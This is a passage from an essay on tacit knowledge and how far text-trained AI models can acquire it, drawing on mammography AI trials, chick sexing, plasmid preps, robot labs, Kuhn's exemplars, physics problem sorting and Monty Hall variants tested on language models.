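Some comparisons do take false alarms into account. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a program that did better than 61% of 101 radiologists on sets of images from earlier studies, without seeing the women's previous mammograms. But it also reports that programs performed about as well as radiologists when compared with the decisions radiologists had made in routine screening. Radiologists may read a test set differently from how they read at work.

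### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from routine screening comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a program used a risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the outcomes two years later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

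| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82, which the university's announcement leads with, could easily be chance, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just within that limit.

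The rise in the share of cancers found needs some care too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, gives the numbers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers recovers the shares in the table, apart from rounding:

6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%
5.0/(5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

With AI support, screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer were found in the next two years. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of tumours at the start, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years. Screening is meant to find dangerous tumours early, but some tumours would never have harmed anyone, and both kinds count as successes in the 80.5% figure. Reassuringly, the improvement held for invasive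 cancers, which can spread. Longer follow-up would show how much women benefited from the earlier detection.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it compared radiologists using a program with radiologists working without one. ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in the same review, comes closer to testing a program on its own. AI reading alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04. These results are good evidence that a program can learn a large part of one kind of connoisseurship from images.

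### What text can teach about seeing

These cases are not evidence that text can teach the skill. The Swedish software learned to read mammograms from images, whereas a general language model trained on every radiology textbook would have learned from text.

The chick-sexing sheet is better evidence about what text can teach, and it shows what the learner must already have. The novices could see, and they already knew what a ball and a pine tree look like, so the sheet only had to connect a familiar shape with the right spot in an unfamiliar picture. Biederman and Shiffrar give an even shorter example with drawings of seven tanks. If the rear of the turret is completely curved, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact, and otherwise to NATO. That one sentence is enough for a reader who can see the drawings to sort all seven.

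A text-trained model can store that sentence and pass it on to a person, who then examines the chick. The model could also ask the person whether the bead looks round or pointed and draw the conclusion itself. That should work for the common types but would probably fail for the rare ones, because a beginner who doesn't know which detail matters won't mention it. The novice laboratory workers had the same trouble when they typed questions to a model.

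A user can give a model that accepts images the instruction sheet along with the picture. Repeating the 1987 experiment with such models would show how much the sheet helps and how much labelled examples help. One group of models would sort photographs of chicks unaided, a second would have the sheet, and a third would have an album of labelled examples. The photographs would have to be new, because the old ones and their answers have been in print for decades and the models may have seen them in training. If the sheet helped with common types and only the album helped with rare ones, the models would be learning much as the sexers did.

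### Turning decisions back into words

Biederman and Shiffrar found their rule by looking for what the areas chosen by an expert had in common. Language models can now attempt this step themselves, at least where the decisions are in writing. For example, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o draw guidance from expert tutors' replies to pupils.

Their title, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, claims more than they measured. They measured the quality of the replies people and models wrote using the guidance, not whether the guidance describes how the experts decide, and advice can improve a beginner's work without doing that. General tips from a college's web page on correcting students, which had nothing to do with these experts, produced replies with about the same overall score as the guidance drawn from examples. That guidance scored 0.4 points out of 10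 higher than the tips on usefulness, but lower on how caring the replies were. Its advantage over the procedure drawn from interviews with the experts had been mainly in caring. It looks as though the guidance from examples combined the experts' knowledge of mathematics teaching with the warmth of the general tips. If so, adding a line about encouragement to the experts' procedure might have closed most of the gap between the two, but Cho and colleagues did not try this.

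Some of their further tests do suggest that the model learned from the experts' decisions. Guidance based on one to three exchanges was poor and unstable, but it improved with more exchanges before levelling off. The ability also depended on the model. When they repeated the work with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, replies that followed the experts' own procedure scored higher.

The chick study tested its explanation in a better way, by checking whether people who followed it made the same mistakes as the expert. A correct account of how someone judges should reproduce their errors as well as their successes, which is why the rise in correlation from 0.21 to 0.82 is so informative. Researchers could test Cho and colleagues' method the same way, by having novices follow the model's guidance on cases that experts often get wrong.

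Tsoukas (2002) holds that tacit knowledge cannot be "captured" or "converted" into words, and is visible only in what people do. This may well be true of the professional sexers, who did not start using Biederman and Shiffrar's watermelon rule once it was written down. Polanyi himself, however, thought that picking out the separate clues makes a person lose sight of the whole for a time, but deepens their understanding if they then put the clues back together. The novices had to put them back together for themselves, with 18 pictures to practise on. A person or a model can learn from a sentence about the bead even if no sexer ever thought in those terms.

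Whoever writes such rules also has to choose between describing how experts decide and teaching novices to sex chicks correctly. All five professionals called the one misleading female a male. Rules drawn from their decisions should lead a novice to make the same mistake, but rules drawn from dissected chicks should not.

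## The plasmid prep and the replacement of skill by kits and machines

Hatcheries have largely stopped needing chick sexers for some breeds, because breeders have produced crosses in which male and female chicks hatch with differently coloured down. Anyone can sort these chicks, so the breeders didn't have to find out how the sexers judged a bead. Molecular biologists have similarly reduced the need for many of their own skills, and sociologists have followed one of these, the plasmid prep, quite closely.

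A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its main chromosome. Biologists insert a gene into a plasmid, let bacteria copy the plasmid as they multiply, and then separate the plasmids from the chromosomes and the rest of the cells. This last step is called the plasmid prep.

### A chore that everyone did differently

The sociologists Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch spent time in genetic engineering laboratories and interviewed scientists about the plasmid prep. They chose it because it seemed to be becoming standard. Manuals listed the steps, suppliers had begun to sell kits, and senior scientists gave the job to juniors as a chore. Jordan and Lynch published their findings in a 1992 book chapter, which the 2020 newsletter essay *The Plasmid Prep by Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch* summarises. Each laboratory had something like its own dialect of the procedure,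 and laboratories disagreed about what counted as a good result. Those that worked together drifted towards the same procedure, though new equipment could change it again.

The head of one laboratory ordered everyone to follow a supplier's protocol rigorously, and the results became acceptable. The group later discovered that one technician had been leaving out two steps without realising it. His results were superb, and he finished in two hours instead of three. The others adopted his version and were still teaching it after he had left. A person or model that learned the prep from the supplier's text would have kept two steps that the laboratory did not need.

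Edward, a new postdoctoral researcher, asked his nine colleagues to show him how they did the prep. He got nine methods, all different from the manual, and nobody could give him a sensible reason for the differences. He told Jordan and Lynch that he had lost friends by insisting that there must be one. He tried to follow the written procedure, which failed for a long time and then began to work. "I'm not doing things any differently, things are just working better," he told them, and he called the experience magical. The most likely explanation is that he was doing something differently, perhaps handling the tubes more gently, and couldn't tell. If so, he had acquired somatic tacit knowledge by making what he called "all the mistakes".

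Some laboratories had odder habits. One turned off the overhead lights whenever anyone worked with DNA, which inconvenienced everyone else in the room. Some used only certain flasks, and others sterilised equipment that was already sterile.

It is easy to see why nobody could justify such habits. Suppose a prep works 90% of the time with the lights on, and that darkness would raise this to 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% threshold, a laboratory would need about

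n ≈ 7.84 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

preps with the lights on and as many with them off. Nobody does 860 preps to settle an argument about a light switch. Some of the habits may have been knowledge and others superstition, and the people who had them were in no position to say which. A model that had read all nine of Edward's colleagues' notebooks would be no better off, unless the notebooks also recorded the failures.

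Lynch (2002), in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, notes that molecular biologists know protocols do not describe exactly what people do at the bench. The difference usually does no harm, but in criminal trials defence lawyers have cross-examined forensic technicians about it, and it has affected how courts judged the evidence.

### What the kit maker takes over

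Black-boxing means building a skilled procedure into a kit, an instrument or a standard protocol so that users no longer need the skill. Jordan and Lynch doubted that the plasmid prep had become a black box, because everyone called it standard but did it differently. A commercial kit comes closer, but it replaces only some of the judgments the prep requires.

| Judgment | Without a kit | With a kit |
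|---|---|---|
| Are the solutions pure and of the right strength? | Researcher | Maker |
| How can the plasmid be separated cleanly from everything else? | Researcher | Maker |
| How long and how hard should one mix? | Researcher | Maker sets the limits, researcher keeps within them |
| Which portion contains the DNA at this stage? | Researcher | Researcher |
| Is the product good enough for the next experiment? | Researcher | Researcher |

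The separation used to be the hardest part. In one older method, researchers spun the DNA at high speed in a dense salt solution and then drew off the right layer. In most kits, the DNA sticks to a material while the rest washes away. A University of San Diego handout rates the product of one widely used kit as at least as pure as DNA that has been through two rounds of the spinning method, and the kit takes a fraction of the time. Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes plasmids, tells researchers that they can always do without a kit, but that kits are quick and easy and avoid some unpleasant chemicals. Because the kits' separation doesn't depend on drawing off a layer by hand, the manufacturers did not need to work out how a skilled researcher did it.

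A manufacturer can also afford the 860 preps because it sells to thousands of laboratories. It can test which steps matter and choose conditions that tolerate some carelessness. Suppose a procedure has ten points where a beginner can go wrong, with a 5% chance of error at each. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the manufacturer removes six of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%, without any increase in the beginner's skill.

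Kit users still have to understand what they are doing. A teaching manual, LibreTexts' *Plasmid DNA Extraction (Mini-Prep)*, has students mark on the protocol where their DNA is at every stage so that they don't lose it. NEB, which makes kits, warns that mixing too roughly breaks the bacterium's own chromosome, pieces of which then contaminate the plasmid. Labs also still have their own versions of the protocol. The Galloway Lab at MIT, for example, describes the one on its *Plasmid Prepping* web page as "adapted from" the protocol in the kit box.

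When a prep fails, the researcher needs to know what was happening at each step. If the product contains long pieces of DNA that shouldn't be there, someone who learned the prep by hand would suspect rough mixing. A kit user might not, but she can check the lists of common faults that manufacturers publish. A model can learn these lists too. But neither the lists nor the model is likely to cover a strange bacterial strain or a bad batch of one solution, and a researcher who has only ever used kits has had little practice at working out such problems herself.

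### Fujimura's packages

Plasmid kits were part of a larger change. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Fujimura argued that many American cancer researchers took up molecular biology at about the same time because molecular biologists had offered them a package. It combined the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes, with a set of standardised tools for manipulating DNA. The theory supplied questions, and the tools let an ordinary laboratory answer them within the few years that a grant lasts. In 1983, the first year the US National Institutes of Health counted oncogene projects separately, it funded 54 of them with $5.5 million. In 1987 it funded 648 with $103.2 million. Some of that growth was probably relabelling, since by then researchers had good reason to describe their work as oncogene research.

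The tools came as manuals, ready-made materials and machines. Fujimura quotes the physicist turned biologist Walter Gilbert on how easy it was to learn his group's method of sequencing, or reading the order of the chemical units (bases) in DNA. Gilbert gave the method to a student, Gregor Sutcliffe, who had never sequenced anything. Sutcliffe took seven months to read about 1,000 bases, then read the remaining 3,400 or so bases of the plasmid in six months, roughly four times as fast. The method could be taught, but Sutcliffe still gained much of his speed through practice, or possibly by working longer hours, since Gilbert says he had become very enthusiastic. By 1986 machines could do the sequencing, and the operator had to know only which chemicals to put in.

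Fujimura describes standardised technologies as tacit knowledge "made explicit and routine". That description fits the manuals better than it fits some of her other examples. At one time, she says, a biologist needed "golden hands" to separate pieces of DNA by length in a centrifuge, and few people tried. Then companies began to sell equipment for electrophoresis, which uses an electric field to pull DNA through a gel, where short pieces travel faster than long ones. Experiments that needed the separation flourished. Electrophoresis made the centrifuge skill unnecessary without anyone having to explain it.

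Packages also contain decisions that their users may never examine. One oncogene laboratory received so many requests for its probes (pieces of DNA that pick out a matching gene) that a technician did nothing but make and send them. The laboratory eventually gave its stocks to a national collection, where any researcher could order them. Each probe reflected its makers' hypotheses about which genes were involved in cancer. The package spread the ability to do these experiments faster than the ability to judge them. One of the people Fujimura interviewed described cell biologists at a conference who were awed by a talk on oncogenes but could not assess the difficulties in the data.

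### Antibodies

Making monoclonal antibodies stayed a craft for longer. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise foreign substances, and biologists use them to find particular molecules in a sample. Researchers used to collect them as a mixture from the blood of immunised animals, and needed more animals whenever they ran out (National Research Council, *Monoclonal Antibody Production*, 1999). The hybridoma method, which dates from 1975, fuses an antibody-producing cell with a tumour cell. The fused cell's descendants divide indefinitely and all make the same antibody.

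The sociologists Alberto Cambrosio and Peter Keating studied people who used this method, and published *Going Monoclonal* in the same 1988 journal issue as Fujimura's article. Its subtitle refers to "art, science, and magic", and the practitioners they describe talked openly about which parts of their work were art, which were science, and which were magic. Their knowledge was tacit in the sense that they could not convey the art in a protocol, even though they could discuss it at length.

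Hybridomas were harder to turn into kits than plasmid preps for several reasons. The cells are alive and vary from week to week. A researcher can spot a failed plasmid prep the same day but may wait weeks to learn whether a fusion has worked, so she has far fewer chances to learn from her mistakes. Each new target is also a new problem that a manufacturer cannot test in advance.

Researchers eventually found a way to avoid part of the craft. The Scientist's *Monoclonal Antibodies Power Scientific Innovation* describes how they now often read the genetic sequence of an antibody from a hybridoma and have standard laboratory cells produce it. This gives them a lasting, reproducible supply without having to keep the original cells healthy, because the sequence, which is only a string of letters, is enough to make the antibody again. Researchers who start with a hybridoma still need the older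 skills to find a good antibody.

### Models that plan and robots that pipette

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The two companies asked GPT-5 to improve a standard method of copying DNA in bacteria, using a harmless test system. Scientists carried out the changes the model proposed and gave it the results for the next round. Apart from answering its questions, they gave it no advice. The best version of the method yielded 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

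The partners also had a robot repeat one of the comparisons from plain English instructions. The modified method beat the standard one by a factor of 2.1 in the robot's hands and 2.4 in human hands, but the robot's plates had only about a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI suggests that it may have missed some nuances of handling cells. If clumsy handling cuts every result to a fraction c of what it should be, a comparison between methods A and B comes out the same, because

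(c × A) / (c × B) = A / B

A clumsy robot can therefore be good enough for comparing methods but a poor choice for someone who needs the colonies.

At Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, robots did much more of the work. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and the robots tested more than 36,000 of them, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The protein's cost fell from $698 to $422 a gram, about 40%. The protein chosen for the test glows green, so nobody needed a trained eye to see whether a mixture had worked.

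Buntz (2026), in *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs*, reports that people still prepared the ingredients, loaded the supplies, and corrected the strength of the stock solutions when early results varied too much. Partway through, they also improved two of the main ingredients. The biggest gain came at that stage, but by then GPT-5 also had access to the internet and a recent paper on the problem, so we can't say how much of the 40% was due to the model. One of GPT-5's plans included so many ingredients that the amount of water came out negative. A person at the bench would hardly write down that this is impossible, and the technicians ran the experiments anyway, in a slightly larger volume.

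Shetty told NPR that she used to rush the design of an experiment because she had all the pipetting to do, and that she now spends longer on it. In the same story, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Michigan Public, 2026), she and her co-founder Jason Kelly both say that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes new materials from powders, runs overnight with nobody in the room. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills, the system alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix it. In the early days the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Robots had taken over the manual work, but outside researchers disputed how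 the results were interpreted. They questioned whether the dozens of new materials reported in a 2023 paper were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper.

Hammang, in a dissertation on biotechnology in the San Francisco Bay Area, goes further, arguing that companies automate biological work only by adding custom-built equipment, physical labour and tacit institutional knowledge. That fits Berkeley and Ginkgo while engineers are building and adjusting the system, but it fits less well once a laboratory can order a finished product. The mixture from the GPT-5 work is now on sale, and a buyer can use it without knowing how Ginkgo's staff stabilized the early results.

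### How much a model can do without

So people can make a practice require less tacit knowledge without writing that knowledge down. A physicist who can buy a working TEA laser doesn't need to know about the capacitor lead, and a model that sends its experiments to robots doesn't need to know how a pipette should feel. A text-trained model may therefore need less tacit knowledge than a scientist did in 1990, even if it is no better at acquiring it.

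Automation also turns some of the remaining skill into text. The Guardian has described how researchers who send work to remote, robot-run laboratories must turn a phrase like "mix the samples" into exact instructions for a particular machine. Models can read and write such instructions. According to R&D World, the common interface Anthropic introduced in the summer of 2026 carries a model's instructions to laboratory instruments and returns the measurements.

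Most laboratories are a long way from this. Shetty estimates that people still do 99% of bench science by hand, though her company sells the alternative. A forum post, *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, describes robots sitting unused in biology laboratories. This may be because they take so long to program. If it takes S hours to program a robot for a task and the robot then saves h hours per run, it saves time overall only after S/h runs. With 40 hours of programming and half an hour saved per run, that is 80 runs, and many experiments change long before then. If a model can cut the programming to two hours, it takes only four runs. Models may therefore make robots useful for tasks that people now do by hand only because they do them so rarely.

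New techniques are the hardest to turn into kits. A company makes a kit when enough people want to do the same thing, so a group that has just invented a method has no kit, and its members' unwritten knowledge matters as much as it did in the laser laboratories. Unusual samples cause trouble even for old techniques, because the maker tested the kit on ordinary ones. When Ginkgo tried its best mixture on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in visible amounts. Shetty commented that "you get what you screen for", and she thought each new aim would need more rounds of testing.

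Repairing a machine requires knowing that particular machine, including any changes its owners have made to it. A model with access to the A-Lab's cameras could probably learn to recognise a jammed rack from a log of earlier jams, if the students who cleared them had kept one. The manufacturer's manual would help less, since it presumably doesn't mention the finger.

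## Physics problems and Kuhn's account of learning from examples

Physics students regularly told Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, that they had understood a chapter but couldn't do the problems at the end of it. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn observed that these students could nearly always manage the algebra but got stuck earlier, when they had to turn the words of the problem into equations. The difficulty went away once a student found a way to see the problem as like one she had already solved.

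Kuhn called these solved problems exemplars. He had used "paradigm" so freely in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that one reader counted at least 22 senses of it. He separated the senses in a 1969 postscript and in *Second Thoughts*, and used "exemplar" for the one he thought most fundamental, a concrete problem whose solution a scientific community accepts as a model. Students entering the same specialty work through nearly the same exemplars.

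Students need exemplars because a law changes its form from one problem to the next. Newton's second law is f = ma. For an object that has fallen a distance s, it becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²

and for a pendulum of length l at an angle θ it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

For two weights joined by springs, Newton's second law becomes a pair of equations. Before doing any algebra, the student has to decide what counts as the force and which acceleration matters. Kuhn noted that physicists often agree on the right form of the law for a problem none of them has seen before.

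### A ball, a pendulum and a tank of water

Kuhn's best example is a chain of three problems. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb a second slope, however steep, to the height it started from. He learned to see a pendulum the same way, as a weight that falls and climbs back. To work out how a solid body swings, Christiaan Huygens then imagined it as many small pendulums tied together, with the ties cut in mid-swing so that each one rose on its own. He reasoned that their common centre of gravity must rise exactly as far as it had fallen.

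Daniel Bernoulli applied this pattern to water running out of a small hole in a tank, at a depth h below the surface. Let the total mass of water be M. In a short time a mass m escapes, and the tank looks just as it did before except that a thin layer has gone from the top. In effect, a mass m has fallen from the surface to the hole, so the centre of gravity of all the water has dropped by

(m/M) × h

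Now imagine that every particle rises as far as its speed will carry it. Anything moving upwards at speed v rises v²/2g, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The water still in the tank is hardly moving, so only the escaped water rises, and it lifts the common centre of gravity by

(m/M) × v²/2g

If the water behaves like Huygens's pendulum, the rise equals the drop. The masses cancel, leaving

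v = √(2gh)

Water leaving a hole 0.2 metres below the surface therefore comes out at √(2 × 9.8 × 0.2), or about 2 metres per second, the same speed a stone reaches after falling 0.2 metres. A hole four times as deep gives a jet twice as fast.

None of the three men used Newton's laws. Each saw that a new situation resembled an old one, even though a tank of water looks nothing like a pendulum. Physicists have since put part of that resemblance into words as the conservation of energy, but a student who can recite the principle still has to notice that it applies to the tank.

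### Likeness without a rule

A physicist could presumably name some respect in which two problems are alike, but Kuhn thought that students don't learn the likeness by being told it. If they did, what they were told would be a rule, and doing problems would only be practice in applying it. He compared students to a small boy at the zoo whose father points out a swan. The boy calls the next bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. After a few more corrections he can tell swans, geese and ducks apart, though he may be unable to say what a swan is. Apprentice chick sexers learned from corrections in much the same way.

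Kuhn accepted that a philosopher could study a community's past solutions and devise rules that fit them all. But several sets of rules would fit, and they might give different answers in the next case. His example is Ohm's law, that current equals voltage divided by resistance. The philosopher might define resistance as voltage divided by current, or as the value measured with a Wheatstone bridge. Either definition fits everything physicists have measured so far. But suppose the ratio of voltage to current changes at a higher voltage. By the ratio definition, the resistance must have changed, because the law cannot fail, whereas by the bridge definition the law has broken down. A community that had learned from examples would not have committed itself to either definition.

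Kuhn was also starting to model the zoo lesson on a computer. The machine would convert each stimulus into a list of numbers, with the distance between two lists measuring how different the stimuli were. It would be told which stimuli belonged together and would adjust the conversion until those stimuli formed clusters. Today's embedding models similarly convert texts into lists of numbers so that related texts lie close together. Kuhn's account therefore gives no reason why a machine could not learn likeness from examples.

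The examples are also easy to find. The papers left out the length of the laser builders' capacitor lead, but textbooks give full solutions to inclined plane and pendulum problems. Hardly anyone states what makes the problems alike, yet readers can learn it from text because textbooks include enough cases.

### What physicists see in a problem

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, tested what people learn from physics problems. They asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper. The problems came from a standard textbook, Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, and were typed on cards.

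All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating disks, and seven grouped two about blocks on a slope. Six of the eight doctoral students grouped two problems that look unrelated but can both be solved with the conservation of energy, and six grouped another pair that look unrelated but can both be solved with Newton's second law. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The doctoral students took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, which fits the idea that they worked out more about each problem before placing it.

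In a further test, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the principles varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems by their objects, while a professor's piles matched the researchers' classification on all but one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate recognised the principles but split the force problems by their objects.

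When the researchers asked people to circle the words that showed how hard a problem was, the experts almost always circled words that the novices had circled too. But two experienced teachers explained their approach with phrases such as "before and after situation" and "no external forces", which describe things a reader has to infer, while the novices pointed to springs and friction.

Chi's groups had only eight people each, and later studies found a less clear contrast between experts and novices. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts mostly judged by principle but did clearly worse when surface features were misleading. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the exercise with three introductory classes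 and reported findings that contrast with Chi's. The difference between experts and novices is probably one of degree.

### Whether models see the same likeness

Language models can now solve most of the problems in the book Chi used. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 90% of the book's end-of-chapter problems, including 96% of the text-only problems and 79% of those that also needed a picture. The book has been in print for decades, though, so many of the solutions may have been in the model's training data.

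Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, gave Chi's sorting instruction and 60 questions from 2008 and 2009 physics exams to GPT-5 Thinking. The model grouped the questions by topics that matter to the solution, such as momentum and collisions, and made no group for cars or springs. Kortemeyer concluded that the result was not novice-like. The test is weak, though, because the model's headings resemble textbook chapter titles and no students sorted the same questions for comparison. Chi's set of 20 problems, which crossed objects with principles, would have been harder to sort by chapter.

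Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, ran a harder test that separates wording from structure. They took 500 competition problems that a language model had reworded and tested whether embedding models could find each original among 117,088 problems. With the heaviest rewording, the two commercial embedding models never ranked the original first. They usually ranked a decoy first that had nearly the same words as the query but different mathematics. In one case the decoy differed from the query only in the direction of an inequality sign.

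Rashid and Kellis then had language models act as judges and pick the original from the top ten candidates. With the heaviest rewording, one embedding model ranked the original in its top ten for 55% of the problems. The best judge picked it in 44% of those cases, or about a quarter of all the problems. The judges gained most on problems from famous competitions, which suggests they partly remembered them. Two of the three judges were small, cheap models, so stronger ones might do better.

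This likeness is also easier to recognize than Kuhn's. *MathNet* (2026), the collection the problems came from, distinguishes problems that differ only in notation, problems that share an idea or method, and problems that share only a subject. The reworded problems are of the first kind, whereas Kuhn's examples, Bernoulli's tank and Huygens's pendulum, share only a method.

The closest test of Kuhn's claim is *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 2,000 problems in four sets, one for each combination of two subjects (probability and combinatorics) and two methods. One method, double counting, finds an unknown by counting the same collection in two ways. The other looks for a quantity that stays the same while everything else changes. They trained small models on 450 worked solutions from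 a single set and then tested them on a different set.

| Training set | Shares with the test problems | Similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, other subject | How to solve them | Lower |
| Same subject, other method | What they are about | Higher |

Training on problems solved by the same method worked better in all 20 comparisons across five models, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The average advantage was 14.3 points with two other subjects and two other methods. Nobody told the models which problems were alike, and judging by the wording would have misled them. A language model wrote the problems, and the researchers kept only those whose natural solution used the intended method, so real problems would be messier. But this is good evidence that a model can learn similarities of method from printed solutions alone.

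### Reading solutions and solving problems

Kuhn thought students had to do the problems. The result from Goudarzi and colleagues suggests that a model can get some of the benefit by reading, partly because in training it has to guess each word before seeing it, like a student who uncovers a worked solution one word at a time. A person can read the same solution without asking what comes next.

However, this student always continues from the author's correct previous line, so she never has to notice that she has chosen the wrong method and go back. Textbooks also seldom print false starts. Training by trial and feedback supplies false starts, because the model writes the whole solution itself. A computer then checks the answer, and the procedure makes successful attempts more likely.

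A made-up example shows how this can teach which method suits a problem. Suppose a model tries energy methods on 30% of its attempts at a certain kind of problem and succeeds 90% of the time with them. On the other 70% it adds up forces and succeeds 40% of the time. If developers retrain it on only the successful attempts, and it comes to imitate them exactly, its new share of energy attempts is

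(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 49%

Each round multiplies the odds in favour of energy methods by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so their share reaches 68% after two rounds and 83% after three. No one has labelled energy methods as the better choice, and the training has used no new human text. The method needs an answer that a computer can check, and a model that never tries energy methods would learn nothing about them.

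### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne doubt that models are learning to reason. They think models seem cleverer each year mainly because people write more and companies correct wrong answers by hand. Their evidence comes from variants of one puzzle.

Monty Hall hosts a game with a car in one box and goats in two others. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens C to show a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should switch, because A still has one chance in three of holding the car and B now has two in three.

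In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still advised the contestant to switch, although she could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume that the models had picked up online discussion of Fraser's version or that someone had inserted the answer. Collins then tried his own version, in which the doors were solid but the goats defecated on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne call this a puzzle, and it is awkward for them because it seems unlikely that anyone had written about that version.

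In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a new prompt, which said that the few survivors of an apocalypse had agreed to play the game and then described the usual choice. All 20 models advised switching to B, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle to a group of people and asked them the same question. They discarded four of the 14 replies, two that gave no reason and two that disputed the standard solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that the goat was now worth more than the car.

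| Choice | Chance of a car | Chance of a goat |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Switch to B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Take the open box C, if allowed | 0 | 1 |

Someone who wants a goat should therefore keep A, or take C, as one of the ten suggested. The gap between people and models is striking, but the comparison is less clear-cut than 10 to 0. Six of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT, so the 20 results are not all independent. The two people who gave bare answers may never have thought of the goat, and discarding them raised the human score. Some of the ten also got the probabilities wrong, but the models did not. The models answered the usual version of the puzzle, while the people answered the question they thought the researchers must be asking.

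In the last stage of Collins and Thorne's account, which they call overshadowing, settled text outweighs a change to the problem. They take two examples from Nikhil Anand. Asked about a dead cat sealed in a box with a radioactive isotope, GPT-4o gave a 50% chance that it would be alive the next day, the stock answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment. Asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that holds them both, it had the farmer going back and forth, as in the old puzzle with a wolf and a cabbage. People also rely on familiar forms, though few would make the mistake about the cat. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) notes that honours physics students often fail basic problems presented differently from the way they learned them.

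Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, once their paper had published the answer. Success would not show whether the models had learned the answer from new text or become better at reasoning. A fairer test would give each new generation of models new, unpublished variants of the puzzle. If models improve only because they are trained on new text, each generation should fail its variants about as often as the one before.

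### Improvement without new human text

Mathematics offers something close to that test. Collins and Thorne wrote that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record does not discuss. A new theorem is one that nobody has proved in print, so a model that proves one cannot have taken the proof from human text. The model will probably use published techniques, as mathematicians do, but combining known techniques to reach an unknown result is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

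The training experiment by Goudarzi and colleagues tests the same explanation on easier problems. A language model wrote both the problems and the worked solutions, so the training added no new human text. In four of the five models, training on problems that use the same method raised accuracy on the unseen problems by about 11 to 17 percentage points. Some of this gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer. But training on problems from the same subject would have taught that too, and it raised accuracy by only 2 to 7 points. The fifth model gained about 10 points from same-method training and lost about 6 from same-subject training.

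Collins and Thorne could reply that the model that wrote the solutions had learned the methods from people. That is surely true, but the smaller models improved without people having to write anything more.

They also partly answer this themselves, because they expect machines to contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, whose members agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Set problems in mathematics fit that description because the question is fixed and anyone can check the answer by agreed rules. But the apocalypse prompt doesn't state the goal, so a model has to work out what a survivor would want. The training experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that models improve only when people write more, but not evidence that models notice an unstated change of purpose.

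### Judging what is worth trying

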